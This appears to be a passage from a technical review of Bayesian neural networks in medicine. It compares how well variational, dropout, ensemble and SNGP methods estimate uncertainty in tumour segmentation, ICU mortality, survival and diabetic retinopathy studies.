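The comparison of accuracy under noise does include a baseline, and VDP did well against it. At the strongest noise tested, VDP was 61.9% accurate on DermaMNIST, against 11.1% for the ordinary network. On PathMNIST the figures were 27.2% and 10.9%, and on OrganAMNIST 22.9% and 20.1%. This advantage is in the predictions themselves and does not depend on using the variance.

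### Segmenting tumours and other structures

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so VDP can produce a map showing where a predicted outline is uncertain. Dera and colleagues tried this in 2021 on brain scans from the BraTS 2015 challenge. They trained a network to classify the pixel at the centre of each of 100,000 small patches, taken from 20 patients with high-grade gliomas, an aggressive kind of brain tumour. They tested it on 372 images and measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two areas, so that a perfect match scores 1.

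| Region and condition | Ordinary network | First-order VDP | Unscented VDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour, clean | 0.781 | 0.808 | 0.853 |
| Tumour core, clean | 0.651 | 0.746 | 0.819 |
| Enhancing tumour, clean | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.837 |
| Whole tumour, attacked | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| Tumour core, attacked | 0.471 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| Enhancing tumour, attacked | 0.439 | 0.698 | 0.754 |

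The unscented version was the most accurate throughout, and both VDP networks performed far better under attack. The Dice score does not evaluate the variances, but Dera and colleagues show uncertainty maps for one example scan, with high uncertainty along the edges of the tumour. They suggest that a physician could use such a map to find the boundaries that need correcting.

*SUPER-Net* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) extends VDP to the U-Net, a widely used segmentation network that shrinks an image to a compact summary and then expands it back to full size. The 2025 version of the paper compares SUPER-Net with an ordinary U-Net, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes and an ensemble of five networks.

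Expanding the image adds new values, and each needs a variance. Up-sampling inserts zeros between existing values, and each zero gets zero variance. Padding adds values around the edge, with a variance that the user chooses. Carannante and colleagues set this variance between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the dataset, and tuned it to balance accuracy against uncertainty. Some of the variance in the output therefore comes from a manual setting instead of the posterior. Their network also drops the covariances, which makes the variances less accurate.

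On clean images, the methods often performed equally well. All four had a Dice score of 0.83 on lung CT scans. SUPER-Net was slightly worse on the rear part of the hippocampus, at 0.74 against 0.76 or 0.77, but better on whole brain tumours, at 0.83 against 0.76 or 0.77. Its main advantage was again on noisy images. When Carannante and colleagues added fairly strong noise to the lung pixels, SUPER-Net scored 0.79 and the others scored between 0.63 and 0.65.

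They also trained the network on 627 scans of slower-growing brain tumours from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where it reached 0.86 on held-out scans. In one of the three sample scans they show, the network missed the tumour completely, but the uncertainty map showed high values where the tumour was. A radiologist would want that warning, but three scans are too few to show how often it would appear.

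The quantitative evidence on uncertainty comes from the BraTS images. Correctly classified pixels had an average variance of 0.007 or 0.008, depending on the region, and wrong ones between 0.289 and 0.336. This ratio of about 40 is strong evidence that the variance ranks wrong pixels above correct ones, although a few wrong pixels with huge variances could produce the same averages. Most of the uncertainty in accurate segmentations also lay along the boundaries, where mistakes are likely with any method, and the paper does not compare the variance with a simple score such as p(1 − p). The averages for wrong pixels again exceed 0.25, the maximum variance of a single probability, though each figure may add up the variances of several classes.

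Carannante and colleagues then removed uncertain pixels from one brain scan and recalculated the Dice scores. Without noise, this improved the scores for every region with all three uncertainty methods. For the tumour core, dropout's score rose most, from 0.85 to 0.91, while SUPER-Net's rose from 0.89 to 0.90. With noise, SUPER-Net's score for the core rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but dropout's score for the whole tumour fell from 0.56 to 0.11 because the method removed tumour pixels that it had classified correctly. One scan is too little evidence to generalise from, and the paper does not give the number of pixels removed. Its main text reports no calibration error, reliability curve or coverage figure.

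### The case for learning the variance

Carannante and colleagues argue that dropout and ensembles measure uncertainty only after training, when it is too late to correct it. In VDP the variance is part of the loss, so wrong predictions with small variances are penalized heavily, and minimizing the loss favors higher variance where the network tends to fail. The argument is sound for error ranking, and the results on clean images fit it. VDP is also faster here than the alternatives. When propagating only variances, SUPER-Net took about 2.4 times as long per image as an ordinary U-Net, compared with 20 times for the dropout network and five times for the ensemble.

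The argument is weaker against Bayes by Backprop, which also learns its standard deviations during training. None of the four studies compares VDP with Bayes by Backprop on medical data.

Dera and colleagues conjecture that propagating the variance also explains the robustness to noise. In their tests on handwritten digits, the scores entering the softmax shrank as attacks grew stronger, and other researchers had found that penalising large scores can make a network more robust. They ruled out the possibility that the VDP network seemed robust only because attackers could not rely on its gradients. Attacks built from a separate ordinary network generally did less damage than attacks built from the VDP network itself, whereas unreliable gradients would have produced the opposite result.

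A learned variance can still be the wrong size. For a fixed prediction, the VDP loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so researchers could check this by sorting patients or images by predicted variance and comparing it with the average squared error in each group. None of the four studies reports this test, but some of the published variances are too large to pass it. The squared error of a probability cannot exceed 1, so a median variance of 21.39 is at least 21 times too large. An interval's width is proportional to the standard deviation, so one built from this variance would be at least 4.6 times too wide.

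These studies directly support only one of the three properties that papers call calibration, error ranking, and even that failed under some attacks. None of them measures coverage or plots a VDP network's predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. The missing odds correction suggests that the mortality model would do badly on such a plot. Evidence about other variational networks gives no reason to assume good results. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes from earlier work that maximising the ELBO does not by itself produce well-calibrated predictions, and that these networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration can also improve without better error ranking. Wieczorek and colleagues describe an earlier propagation method, tested outside medicine, that improved calibration but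 not selective prediction.

No one appears to have replicated these medical results independently, or to have deployed VDP clinically since the mortality app. Ghulam Rasool is an author of all four studies, and Dimah Dera and Nidhal Bouaynaya are authors of the three on images. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, Ziaee and Ovens (2026) survey work mainly from 2021 to early 2025. They give moment propagation one sentence in their discussion of variational methods, calling its uncertainty estimates more reliable but citing no calibration figures. They describe deep ensembles as commonly well calibrated. Carannante and colleagues say that SUPER-Net needs prospective validation before routine clinical use, and that small datasets, rare structures and the choice of prior are likely to cause problems.

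## Evidence from hospital records and survival data

Most Bayesian networks for hospital records sample their weights instead of using VDP. Several studies compare them with ensembles or ordinary networks, often on the public databases that Epifano and colleagues used for their deployed mortality model. These studies test whether a distribution over weights improves risk predictions or helps to detect errors or unfamiliar patients.

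### Newborns in an adult model

*Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (2019) reports one of the earlier tests, in which a network with two hidden layers of 128 units learned to predict death from 25 features. The network was trained with Bayes by Backprop on 36,944 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and tested on another 9,237. Its uncertainty score was the variance of a patient's predicted risk across draws of the weights.

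The researchers left all 7,821 newborns out of training. Before testing the network on them, they replaced features that would obviously identify newborns, such as age and weight, with averages from the training data. The network's uncertainty was still about 230% higher on average for newborns, and 130% higher for an ethnic minority left out in the same way. The variance detected newborns with an AUROC of 0.76, while the output of an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

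The variance had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the ordinary network's output (0.84 against 0.80) but a lower area under the precision–recall curve (0.33 against 0.38). If each score was tested on its own network's errors, these figures are hard to compare, because the area under the precision–recall curve tends to be higher for a network that makes more errors. A better baseline would have been p(1 − p) from the Bayesian network itself.

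The paper also derives an upper limit on the log loss. Since the variance v of a risk cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), the average risk p̄ must lie between ½ − ½√(1 − 4v) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4v). With a variance of 0.09, the average risk is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the log loss cannot exceed 2.3. But this holds for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, including draws from a useless posterior. The limit also grows without bound as the variance approaches zero, so it does not rule out large losses from confident mistakes.

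In the test data, the most uncertain 20% of patients contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain 20%. The same uncertainty scores also sorted the errors of a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees. The paper suggests that a hospital could run a Bayesian network only for its uncertainty and use a better model for the predictions. A simpler explanation for the transfer, though, is that patients with a risk near 50% are hard for every model to predict, and the variance tends to be highest for them.

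### Two hundred networks or one Bayesian network

In their 2020 conference paper, Dusenberry and colleagues also compared their ensemble of 200 networks, whose predicted risks varied widely for some patients, with variational networks. All the models were recurrent networks, which read a record in order, here in blocks of one day. Their first layer, the embedding, turns each item in the record, such as a drug or a word in a clinical note, into a list of numbers. For the variational networks, the researchers varied which layers had distributions over their weights, and averaged the predictions from 200 draws of those weights. The table gives results on test patients.

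| Model | AUROC, MIMIC-III | Log loss, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 200 ordinary networks | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.787 | 0.244 |
| Distribution on embeddings only | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.773 | 0.162 |
| On the output layer only | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.758 | 0.181 |
| On the hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.171 |
| On the recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.781 | 0.158 |
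| On all weights | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.154 |

On MIMIC-III, the ensemble was best on both measures, but only slightly better than the network with distributions on its embeddings. The ensemble gained little from averaging its members' predictions. Before averaging, the members had a mean AUROC of 0.862 and a mean log loss of 0.209, and their expected calibration error was only 0.016.

On eICU, every variational network had a much better log loss than the ensemble, but the ensemble's figure may be a misprint. It is exactly 0.1000 higher than on the validation patients (0.2435 against 0.1435), while the other models' figures rose by only 0.009 to 0.017. On the validation patients, the ensemble had the second-best log loss, after the network with distributions on all weights.

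A better argument for the Bayesian network is that it needs far fewer parameters than an ensemble. The version with uncertain embeddings has 7.22 million, compared with 6.16 million for each ordinary network and 1.2 billion for the full ensemble. An ensemble of the usual five networks would have about 31 million.

Dusenberry and colleagues also report that the Bayesian network's risk distributions resembled the ensemble's, but they show this for only four patients. With 5,637 validation records, they could have compared the standard deviations from the two methods for every patient. This would have been a useful check on whether a single variational network reproduces the disagreement among retrained networks.

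They also found that words that were rare in the clinical notes generally had more uncertain embeddings, as one would expect when few records move a weight away from its prior. Across the 200 networks, those that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 between the two areas under the precision–recall curve. A hospital that trained only one network would therefore unknowingly favour one sex by chance. Uncertainty also rose with age, but so did mortality. Predicted risks usually vary less near zero, so the greater uncertainty need not mean that the networks had learned less about older patients.

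### Disagreement at the same predicted risk

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with similar predicted risks in order to separate disagreement from risk. The study used a MIMIC-III benchmark of 21,139 patients, with 17 kinds of measurement from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its models were transformers that took each measurement as a separate item with its own time stamp.

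The Bayesian version had two layers with uncertain weights just before the output. The researchers trained it with Bayes by Backprop but replaced the usual normal distribution with a radial one, in which a random direction and a distance from the mean are drawn separately. They compared it with an ensemble of the 33 best transformers from a search over network sizes. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.868 and the Bayesian version 0.862, a difference smaller than the reported variation of 0.011.

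Both models' predicted risks closely matched observed death rates, but only after the researchers recalibrated them by fitting a linear transformation of the output scores. The loss used for this fit included the expected calibration error. The close match is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the risks from the weight distribution or the ensemble were before recalibration.

Next, they discarded the half of patients with the highest uncertainty and measured how much the AUROC changed for the rest. They tried total entropy, mutual information and the variance of the logit (the difference between the scores for death and survival) as measures of uncertainty. To remove the influence of predicted risk, they sorted patients into bins by that risk and ranked uncertainty only within each bin.

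| Uncertainty score | Change in AUROC, ensemble | Change in AUROC, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Logit variance | −0.056 | −0.092 |
| Mutual information within risk bins | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Logit variance within risk bins | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Mutual information seemed useful until the researchers compared patients with similar risks. They blame the softmax, which flattens differences between scores when a risk is close to 0 or 1. The earlier approximations for the variance of a risk and for mutual information show how strong this effect is. For a logit variance of s², they combine to

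I ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s²

If all patients had the same logit variance, ranking them by mutual information would give the same order as ranking them by p(1 − p). For example, with a logit standard deviation of 0.5, a patient with a risk of 0.30 has about 11 times the mutual information of a patient with a risk of 0.02. Logit variance had the opposite problem: it was largest at extreme risks, so discarding the patients with the highest variance removed many of the easiest cases.

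The table supports the claim that disagreement between draws adds almost nothing to the predicted risk when the aim is to find errors. Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that both methods badly underestimate epistemic uncertainty, but an exact posterior could produce the same table, so their conclusion needs other evidence. If the averaged risks are right, patients with the same average risk die equally often however widely their draws vary, and removing those with high disagreement would not improve the AUROC. A large gain within the bins would have meant that the averaged risks were wrong for patients with high disagreement.

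### Why networks may agree where they have no data

The researchers start from the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Training fits the linear pieces to the data, but the loss doesn't encourage different networks to make different predictions elsewhere. In a small example, the researchers trained a network on clusters of points whose values alternated between 1 and −1. When they removed some clusters during training, the network's zigzag became a straight line across the gap. If every network produces that line, their predictions match in the gap even though none has data there. Beyond the outermost clusters, small differences in slope make the predictions diverge, but nothing controls how far.

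A patient in such a gap would have ordinary measurements in an unfamiliar combination. Lindenmeyer and colleagues consider detecting such patients more important in medicine than detecting absurd values such as a negative blood pressure. The newborn result fits their account if newborns lie beyond the edge of the adult data, where networks' predictions can diverge. The theorem of Foong and colleagues, which limits the variance of shallow mean-field networks between two clusters, also fits their account. However, that theorem does not apply to ensembles, and we cannot infer from one toy network how 33 transformers behave on hospital records.

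*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the same research group, tested ensembles more directly by comparing them with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. An SNGP limits how much its hidden layers can distort the distances between inputs, and its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data. On artificial data arranged in stripes, the SNGP flagged all the points between the stripes, while the ensemble flagged almost none.

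One study on MIMIC-III compared an ensemble of eight transformers with a group of four SNGP transformers, and both had an AUROC of about 0.85. The researchers created unfamiliar patients by replacing some or all of a patient's measurements with either random numbers or values from other patients. They flagged a patient if the model's uncertainty was higher than it was for 70% of ordinary test patients. When the replacements were random numbers, the ensemble missed 1.6% of the unfamiliar patients and the SNGP group missed less than 0.7%. When they were values from other patients, which look normal individually, the ensemble missed 33.7% and the SNGP group missed 22.3%.

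A score with no information would have missed about 70% in both tests. The ensemble's disagreement was therefore quite informative, even for unusual combinations, so the collapse that Lindenmeyer and colleagues describe is at most partial in these data. The SNGP's misses are also hard to interpret. Swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes a patient, and the paper notes that the transformers' attention layers did not preserve distances. It also cautions that the altered records may describe patients who could not exist.

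Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their epistemic uncertainty estimates. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, predicted deaths from prostate cancer using data from a large screening trial. Their three approximate Bayesian methods all had an AUROC of 0.86 and good calibration on patients like those in the training data. The quality of their epistemic uncertainty estimates differed markedly, but a hospital could not have used the AUROC or a calibration plot to choose between them.

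### Survival time

Survival models have to learn from patients who were still alive when follow-up ended. These patients are censored, meaning that the data show only how long they survived at least. In the study by Lillelund and colleagues, a network gives each patient a risk score f(x), and the Cox model turns it into a hazard, the death rate at time t among those still alive:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) e^(f(x))

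The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for everyone. Lillelund and colleagues trained an ordinary network, a variational network, a Monte Carlo dropout network and an SNGP on each of four datasets. They measured discrimination by concordance, the probability that, in a comparable pair of patients, the model gave the one who died first a lower chance of surviving to the time of that death.

On MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, concordance was 0.743 for the variational network, 0.748 for dropout, 0.736 for the SNGP and 0.744 for the ordinary network. The figures have no error ranges, so dropout's small lead could be due to chance. The variational network did much worse on SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, where its concordance was 0.531, close to guessing, compared with 0.609 for the ordinary network.

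The next table shows calibration results. Each cell gives the average gap between predicted and observed risks (the ICI), then the p-value for D-calibration, where a value above 0.05 is a pass. The dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.5.

| Dataset and number of patients | Ordinary network | Variational | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, breast cancer, 1,902 | 0.040 (0.853) | 0.062 (0.059) | 0.017 (0.760) | 0.017 (0.964) |
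| SEER, breast cancer, 4,024 | 0.009 (1.000) | 0.027 (0.678) | 0.037 (0.841) | 0.011 (1.000) |
| SUPPORT, 8,873 | 0.069 (0.229) | 0.064 (0.000) | 0.050 (0.000) | 0.075 (0.689) |
| MIMIC-IV, 38,520 | 0.026 (0.068) | 0.096 (0.000) | 0.036 (0.008) | 0.015 (0.230) |

The survival curves of both the ordinary network and the SNGP were D-calibrated on all four datasets, so this result does not show that the SNGP's Gaussian process layer improved calibration. The variational and dropout networks were less well calibrated than the ordinary network. The variational network's curves were D-calibrated on only two datasets, and on MIMIC-IV its predictions were off by almost 10 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary network.

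Lillelund and colleagues suggest that more flexible models can have worse D-calibration, and note that they trained their models for discrimination. The Cox loss compares the scores of patients who are still at risk at the same time, so adding a constant to every score would not change it. The loss therefore does not determine absolute survival probabilities, which also depend on the baseline hazard. Variational inference may not be the cause, since other networks trained with it did somewhat better. An earlier Cox network, for example, passed the D-calibration test on three of the four datasets.

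The variational network's one advantage in accuracy was a lower average error in survival time on SEER. The error was 20% lower than the ordinary network's under one way of counting censored patients, who made up 85% of the data, but only 2% lower under another. The SNGP avoids most of the variational network's extra parameters, but it cannot produce an interval around an individual survival curve. On MIMIC-IV, the ordinary network had 2,849 parameters, the SNGP 3,776 and the variational network 5,700.

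A smaller study also found no gain in accuracy from using a distribution over network weights. Larose, Archambault and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-task Bayesian model combining FDG-PET/CT imaging and clinical data*, used records and scans from 295 men with high-grade prostate cancer to predict spread to the lymph nodes and five survival outcomes. They found no significant difference between a variational network and a matching non-Bayesian network, except on one measure for cancer recurrence, where the non-Bayesian network did better. With only 50 patients in each test set, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They still preferred the Bayesian version for most outcomes because it could report uncertainty.

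### Priors built from damaged records

Changing the prior is another way to improve a variational network. A standard normal prior describes individual weights and contains no information about which patients should be hard to predict. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) introduces MedCertAIn, a method whose prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions for damaged or contradictory records.

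The researchers started from 6,215 intensive care stays with a 48-hour series of measurements from MIMIC-IV and a chest X-ray. To create difficult examples, they damaged all 4,485 training records. They cut off the start of the series, added noise or reversed its time order, and they cropped, flipped, blurred or inverted the X-rays. They also selected 862 undamaged records in which the measurements and the X-ray seemed not to match. A separate model represented each part as a vector, and they picked pairs whose similarity was at least one standard deviation below average.

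Let c(w) be a cost that is high when weights w give confident predictions on these difficult examples. Suppose that the probability of the desired behaviour is proportional to e^(−c(w)). By Bayes' rule, the new prior is then proportional to p(w)e^(−c(w)), where p(w) is the ordinary prior. Putting it into the ELBO gives, apart from a constant,

E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w)) − E_q[c(w)]

The method therefore adds one penalty to the usual objective without having to compute the new prior. The penalty doesn't require outcomes for the difficult examples, because it uses a target of zero for each one, presumably for the logit, which would mean a predicted risk of 0.5.

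The main measure was selective AUROC. The researchers ranked patients by the entropy of the average prediction for each patient, rejected between 0% and 99% of them, and averaged the AUROC for the remaining patients across these rejection rates. All figures in the table are for 1,242 test patients.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
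| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Variational network, standard prior | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Variational network, mismatched records only | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| Variational network, damaged records only | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| MedCertAIn (both) | 0.835 | 0.857 |

Most of the improvement came from the damaged records, which are also the easiest to make. They helped much more with the measurements than with the X-rays. Selective AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.807 for networks given only the measurements, but stayed at about 0.57 for those given only X-rays.

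These gains are in ranking patients for referral, not in calibration, and selective AUROC has a weakness even as a measure of ranking. For the ordinary network, it is far below the plain AUROC, so referring "uncertain" patients made the remaining predictions look worse. This can happen even with a perfectly calibrated model when deaths are rare. Entropy is highest at a risk of 0.5, so the model refers its high-risk patients first and keeps a large group of low-risk patients, among whom it is hard to rank those who die above those who survive.

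In the earlier calibration example with 10,000 patients, two models both have an AUROC of 0.85. One predicts the true death rates (2%, 20% and 68%), and the other, trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, predicts 19%, 74% and 96%. If each model refers the 1,500 patients whose predictions have the highest entropy, the AUROC for the remaining patients is 0.67 for the calibrated model and 0.83 for the other. The second model appears much better only because it overestimates risk.

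MedCertAIn's penalty pulls the predicted risks for damaged records toward 0.5. If it also raised the predicted risks for ordinary patients, part of the gain in selective AUROC could come from that increase. Lechuga López and colleagues analyse calibration separately, and a gain in selective AUROC can't replace that analysis. The rise in plain AUROC from 0.820 to 0.835 is smaller but harder to attribute to a general increase in predicted risk, because shifting all logits by the same amount would not change plain AUROC.

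It is also unclear how much the weight distribution contributed to MedCertAIn's results. The comparison with the standard prior isolates the effect of the difficult examples, since both networks are variational. But none of the baselines in the main comparison had access to the damaged records, and an ordinary network could be trained on them with the same penalty. Training one would show whether MedCertAIn needs a posterior or benefits mainly from the extra examples.

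### Low-rank weight distributions

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* changes the variational family instead of the prior. It writes each weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as a product of two thin matrices:

W = ABᵀ

A has m rows, B has n rows and both have r columns. Each entry of A and B has an independent normal distribution, and training follows Bayes by Backprop. For the 93 × 94 layer in the mortality network of Epifano and colleagues, a mean-field Gaussian needs 17,484 parameters. With r = 10, A and B together need 3,740.

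Although the entries of A and B are independent, the weights are not. Two weights of the same unit share that unit's entries in one of the thin matrices. With r = 1, they are w₁ = a₁b and w₂ = a₂b, and their covariance is

Cov(w₁, w₂) = E(a₁) E(a₂) Var(b)

Suppose b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, while a₁ and a₂ have means of 0.5 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1. The correlation between the weights a₁b and a₂b is then −0.49, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent. In the low-rank family with r = 1, however, two weights of a unit can be negatively correlated only if their means have opposite signs. For any r, weights that share neither a row nor a column are independent.

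This distribution is "singular" because every matrix drawn from it has rank at most r, and such matrices occupy zero volume among all matrices of that size. Monte Carlo dropout has a similar property, which left its KL divergence undefined. The low-rank method avoids the problem by placing the prior on A and B instead of W.

The accuracy lost to the restriction depends on the singular values of the best unrestricted matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. The paper proves that for one matrix, the expected loss changes by at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared singular values left out. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, this square root is 1.1 for a matrix of rank 2, compared with 11.2 for all four values. The bound applies to predictions made with fixed weights, so it does not show that the posterior has the right width.

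Across its benchmarks, the paper reports that low-rank networks detect unfamiliar inputs much better than mean-field networks and are often better calibrated, with up to 33 times fewer parameters than a five-member ensemble. On MIMIC-III, the low-rank network was better than the ensemble at recognising newborns but had a worse likelihood score.

If that score is the average log loss, 0.433 is poor. Predicting the average risk for every patient would give the same score in a group where about 15.6% die, and a better one where fewer die. The clinical gain is therefore in recognising unfamiliar patients, and these figures do not show better risk estimates than an ensemble's.

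### What a weight distribution adds

For patients like those in the training data, averaging over many sets of weights made little difference to discrimination. Averaging 200 networks raised AUROC by 0.002 over a single network, and the ensemble in the MedCertAIn study did not improve on a single network. Ensembles did slightly better than variational networks on MIMIC-III in the studies by Dusenberry and Lindenmeyer. A hospital that only wants accurate risks would probably do as well with one carefully calibrated network, which in the survival data would have done better than the variational network.

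The stronger argument for using a weight distribution is that it can help identify patients unlike those in the training data, with less computation than a large ensemble. So far the clearest clinical evidence comes from newborns, whom hospitals can identify without a Bayesian network. Adults with unfamiliar combinations of ordinary measurements are a more useful test. The closest experiment to this used artificial records, and each of its two methods missed more than a fifth of them.

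## Evidence from medical images and wearable signals

Retinal photographs taken in another country do not stand out the way a newborn does among adult patients, so they can test whether a network's uncertainty still identifies its mistakes when the change in patients is hard to see.

### Referring photographs of the retina

Specialists grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can eventually cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced) using photographs of the back of the eye. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 35,126 American photographs to recognise grade 2 or above. They set aside the photographs whose predictions had the highest total entropy for referral to a specialist and measured accuracy on the rest, first on other American photographs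 and then on photographs taken in India with different cameras.

| Method | American, all | American, half referred | Indian, all | Indian, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 84.3% | 88.1% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |

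The methods were about equally accurate before referral, so the differences after referral come mostly from their uncertainty scores. Mean-field inference did worse than dropout and ensembles on both sets of photographs. It had ranked above dropout in an earlier comparison on small regression datasets, and Filos and colleagues argue that such datasets have led researchers to favor the wrong methods. Mean-field inference adds parameters, so they gave that network narrower layers to keep every model at about 2.5 million parameters, which put it at some disadvantage.

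The ordinary and dropout networks in the table have the same trained weights, and total entropy depends only on the average probability. The rise from 86.1% with the ordinary network to 91.3% with dropout must therefore come from averaging over 100 dropout patterns. Ahmed and colleagues did not include an ordinary network as a baseline when they tested VDP on MedMNIST.

These results provide little evidence about whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. About 20% of the training photographs showed disease of grade 2 or above, and the loss gave those photographs extra weight to balance the classes. Without a correction, the networks would output 0.50 for a true risk of about 0.20, so their entropy was probably highest for patients who were four times as likely to be healthy as ill.

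### The same test with a larger network

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the comparison to ResNet-50, a network about ten times as large. They used five draws per network, three networks per ensemble and at least six training runs per method. The next table gives the AUROC on all photographs and, calculated from the published accuracies, the share of errors that fell among the 70% of photographs with the highest entropy. Referring 70% of photographs at random would catch 70% of the errors.

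| Method | AUROC, American | AUROC, Indian | Errors caught, American | Errors caught, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.922 | 91% | 68% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.833 | 0.914 | 91% | 86% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.940 | 94% | 73% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.942 | 94% | 76% |

With the larger network, the ordinary baseline did almost as well as dropout on American photographs. Referring half of the photographs caught 82% of the ordinary network's errors and 86% of the dropout network's. The same calculation for the 2019 benchmark gives 56% and 72%. The benefit of averaging over weights therefore depends heavily on the network, and the 2019 gap may partly reflect a weak baseline.

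On the Indian photographs, referring the most uncertain cases barely reduced the dropout network's error rate. The network misclassified 13.2% of all photographs and 11.8% of the 30% with the lowest uncertainty. For the ordinary network, referral by uncertainty was slightly worse than referral at random. Yet every method in the table had a higher AUROC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service requires at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for automated screening. Only the dropout networks met this standard on the American photographs, but nearly every method met it on the Indian ones, so a hospital that checked only this standard would have missed the failure of referral.

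Band and colleagues found that the share of diseased eyes did not explain the higher AUROC, and suggested that demographics or camera type may have contributed. The share of diseased eyes could still help explain the failed referrals, because about 41% of the Indian photographs show disease of grade 2 or above, twice the share in the training data. If nothing else differed, each eye's odds of disease would be 2.8 times what the network had learned, and a predicted risk of 0.10 would correspond to a true risk of 0.24. The network would then classify many diseased eyes as healthy with high apparent confidence.

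Mean-field inference had the lowest AUROC in both countries but the most useful uncertainty in India. The mean-field family itself probably doesn't explain this, because Band and colleagues also tested the radial version that Lindenmeyer and colleagues used on hospital records, and it did much worse. After each network referred 70% of the Indian photographs, AUROC on the rest rose from 0.914 to 0.930 for the ordinary mean-field network but fell from 0.907 to 0.664 for the radial one.

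The mean-field network also did badly under a different shift. Band and colleagues trained networks only on grades 0 to 2 and tested them on 3,524 photographs of grades 3 and 4, so every error was a missed case of serious disease. The networks generalised well, probably because advanced disease mostly shows stronger versions of the same signs. Referral raised accuracy further. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the photographs, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. The mean-field network gave low uncertainty to many of the cases it missed, so those cases would not be referred to a specialist.

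### Brain scans from a new site

A dropout-based method performed better on brain scans from an unfamiliar site. In *Knowing What You Know in Brain Segmentation Using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained networks to divide MRI scans into 50 classes. They combined 11,480 scans from more than a hundred sites, using 9,184 for training, 1,148 for choosing settings and 1,148 for testing. They kept another 418 scans, from a separate dataset, out of training entirely. The reference labels came from FreeSurfer, a program that can take a day or more per scan, so an "error" here means a disagreement with FreeSurfer rather than with a human expert.

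Their method, spike-and-slab dropout, combines learned dropout rates with a mean-field Gaussian. Each weight in a filter, or kernel, is

w = b × g

where g has its own normal distribution and b is a switch, nearly always close to 0 or 1, that the whole filter shares. Training learns the probability that the switch is on as well as the means and variances of g. The shared switch makes the weights in a filter covary, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot do. Suppose the switch is on 90% of the time, and two weights have g values with means of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1. The correlation between the weights is then 0.71.

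The table gives Dice scores against FreeSurfer's regions, averaged over the classes.

| Network | Familiar sites | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.776 | 0.737 |
| Spike-and-slab dropout | 0.837 | 0.792 |

All three networks lost about 0.04 at the new site. McClure and colleagues then tested whether entropy within each scan was higher for wrong voxels (three-dimensional pixels) than for correct ones. Spike-and-slab dropout had a significantly higher AUROC on this test than the other networks at both familiar and new sites. Learning the uncertainty seems to have helped, since standard dropout, which used a fixed rate, segmented scans hardly more accurately than the ordinary network.

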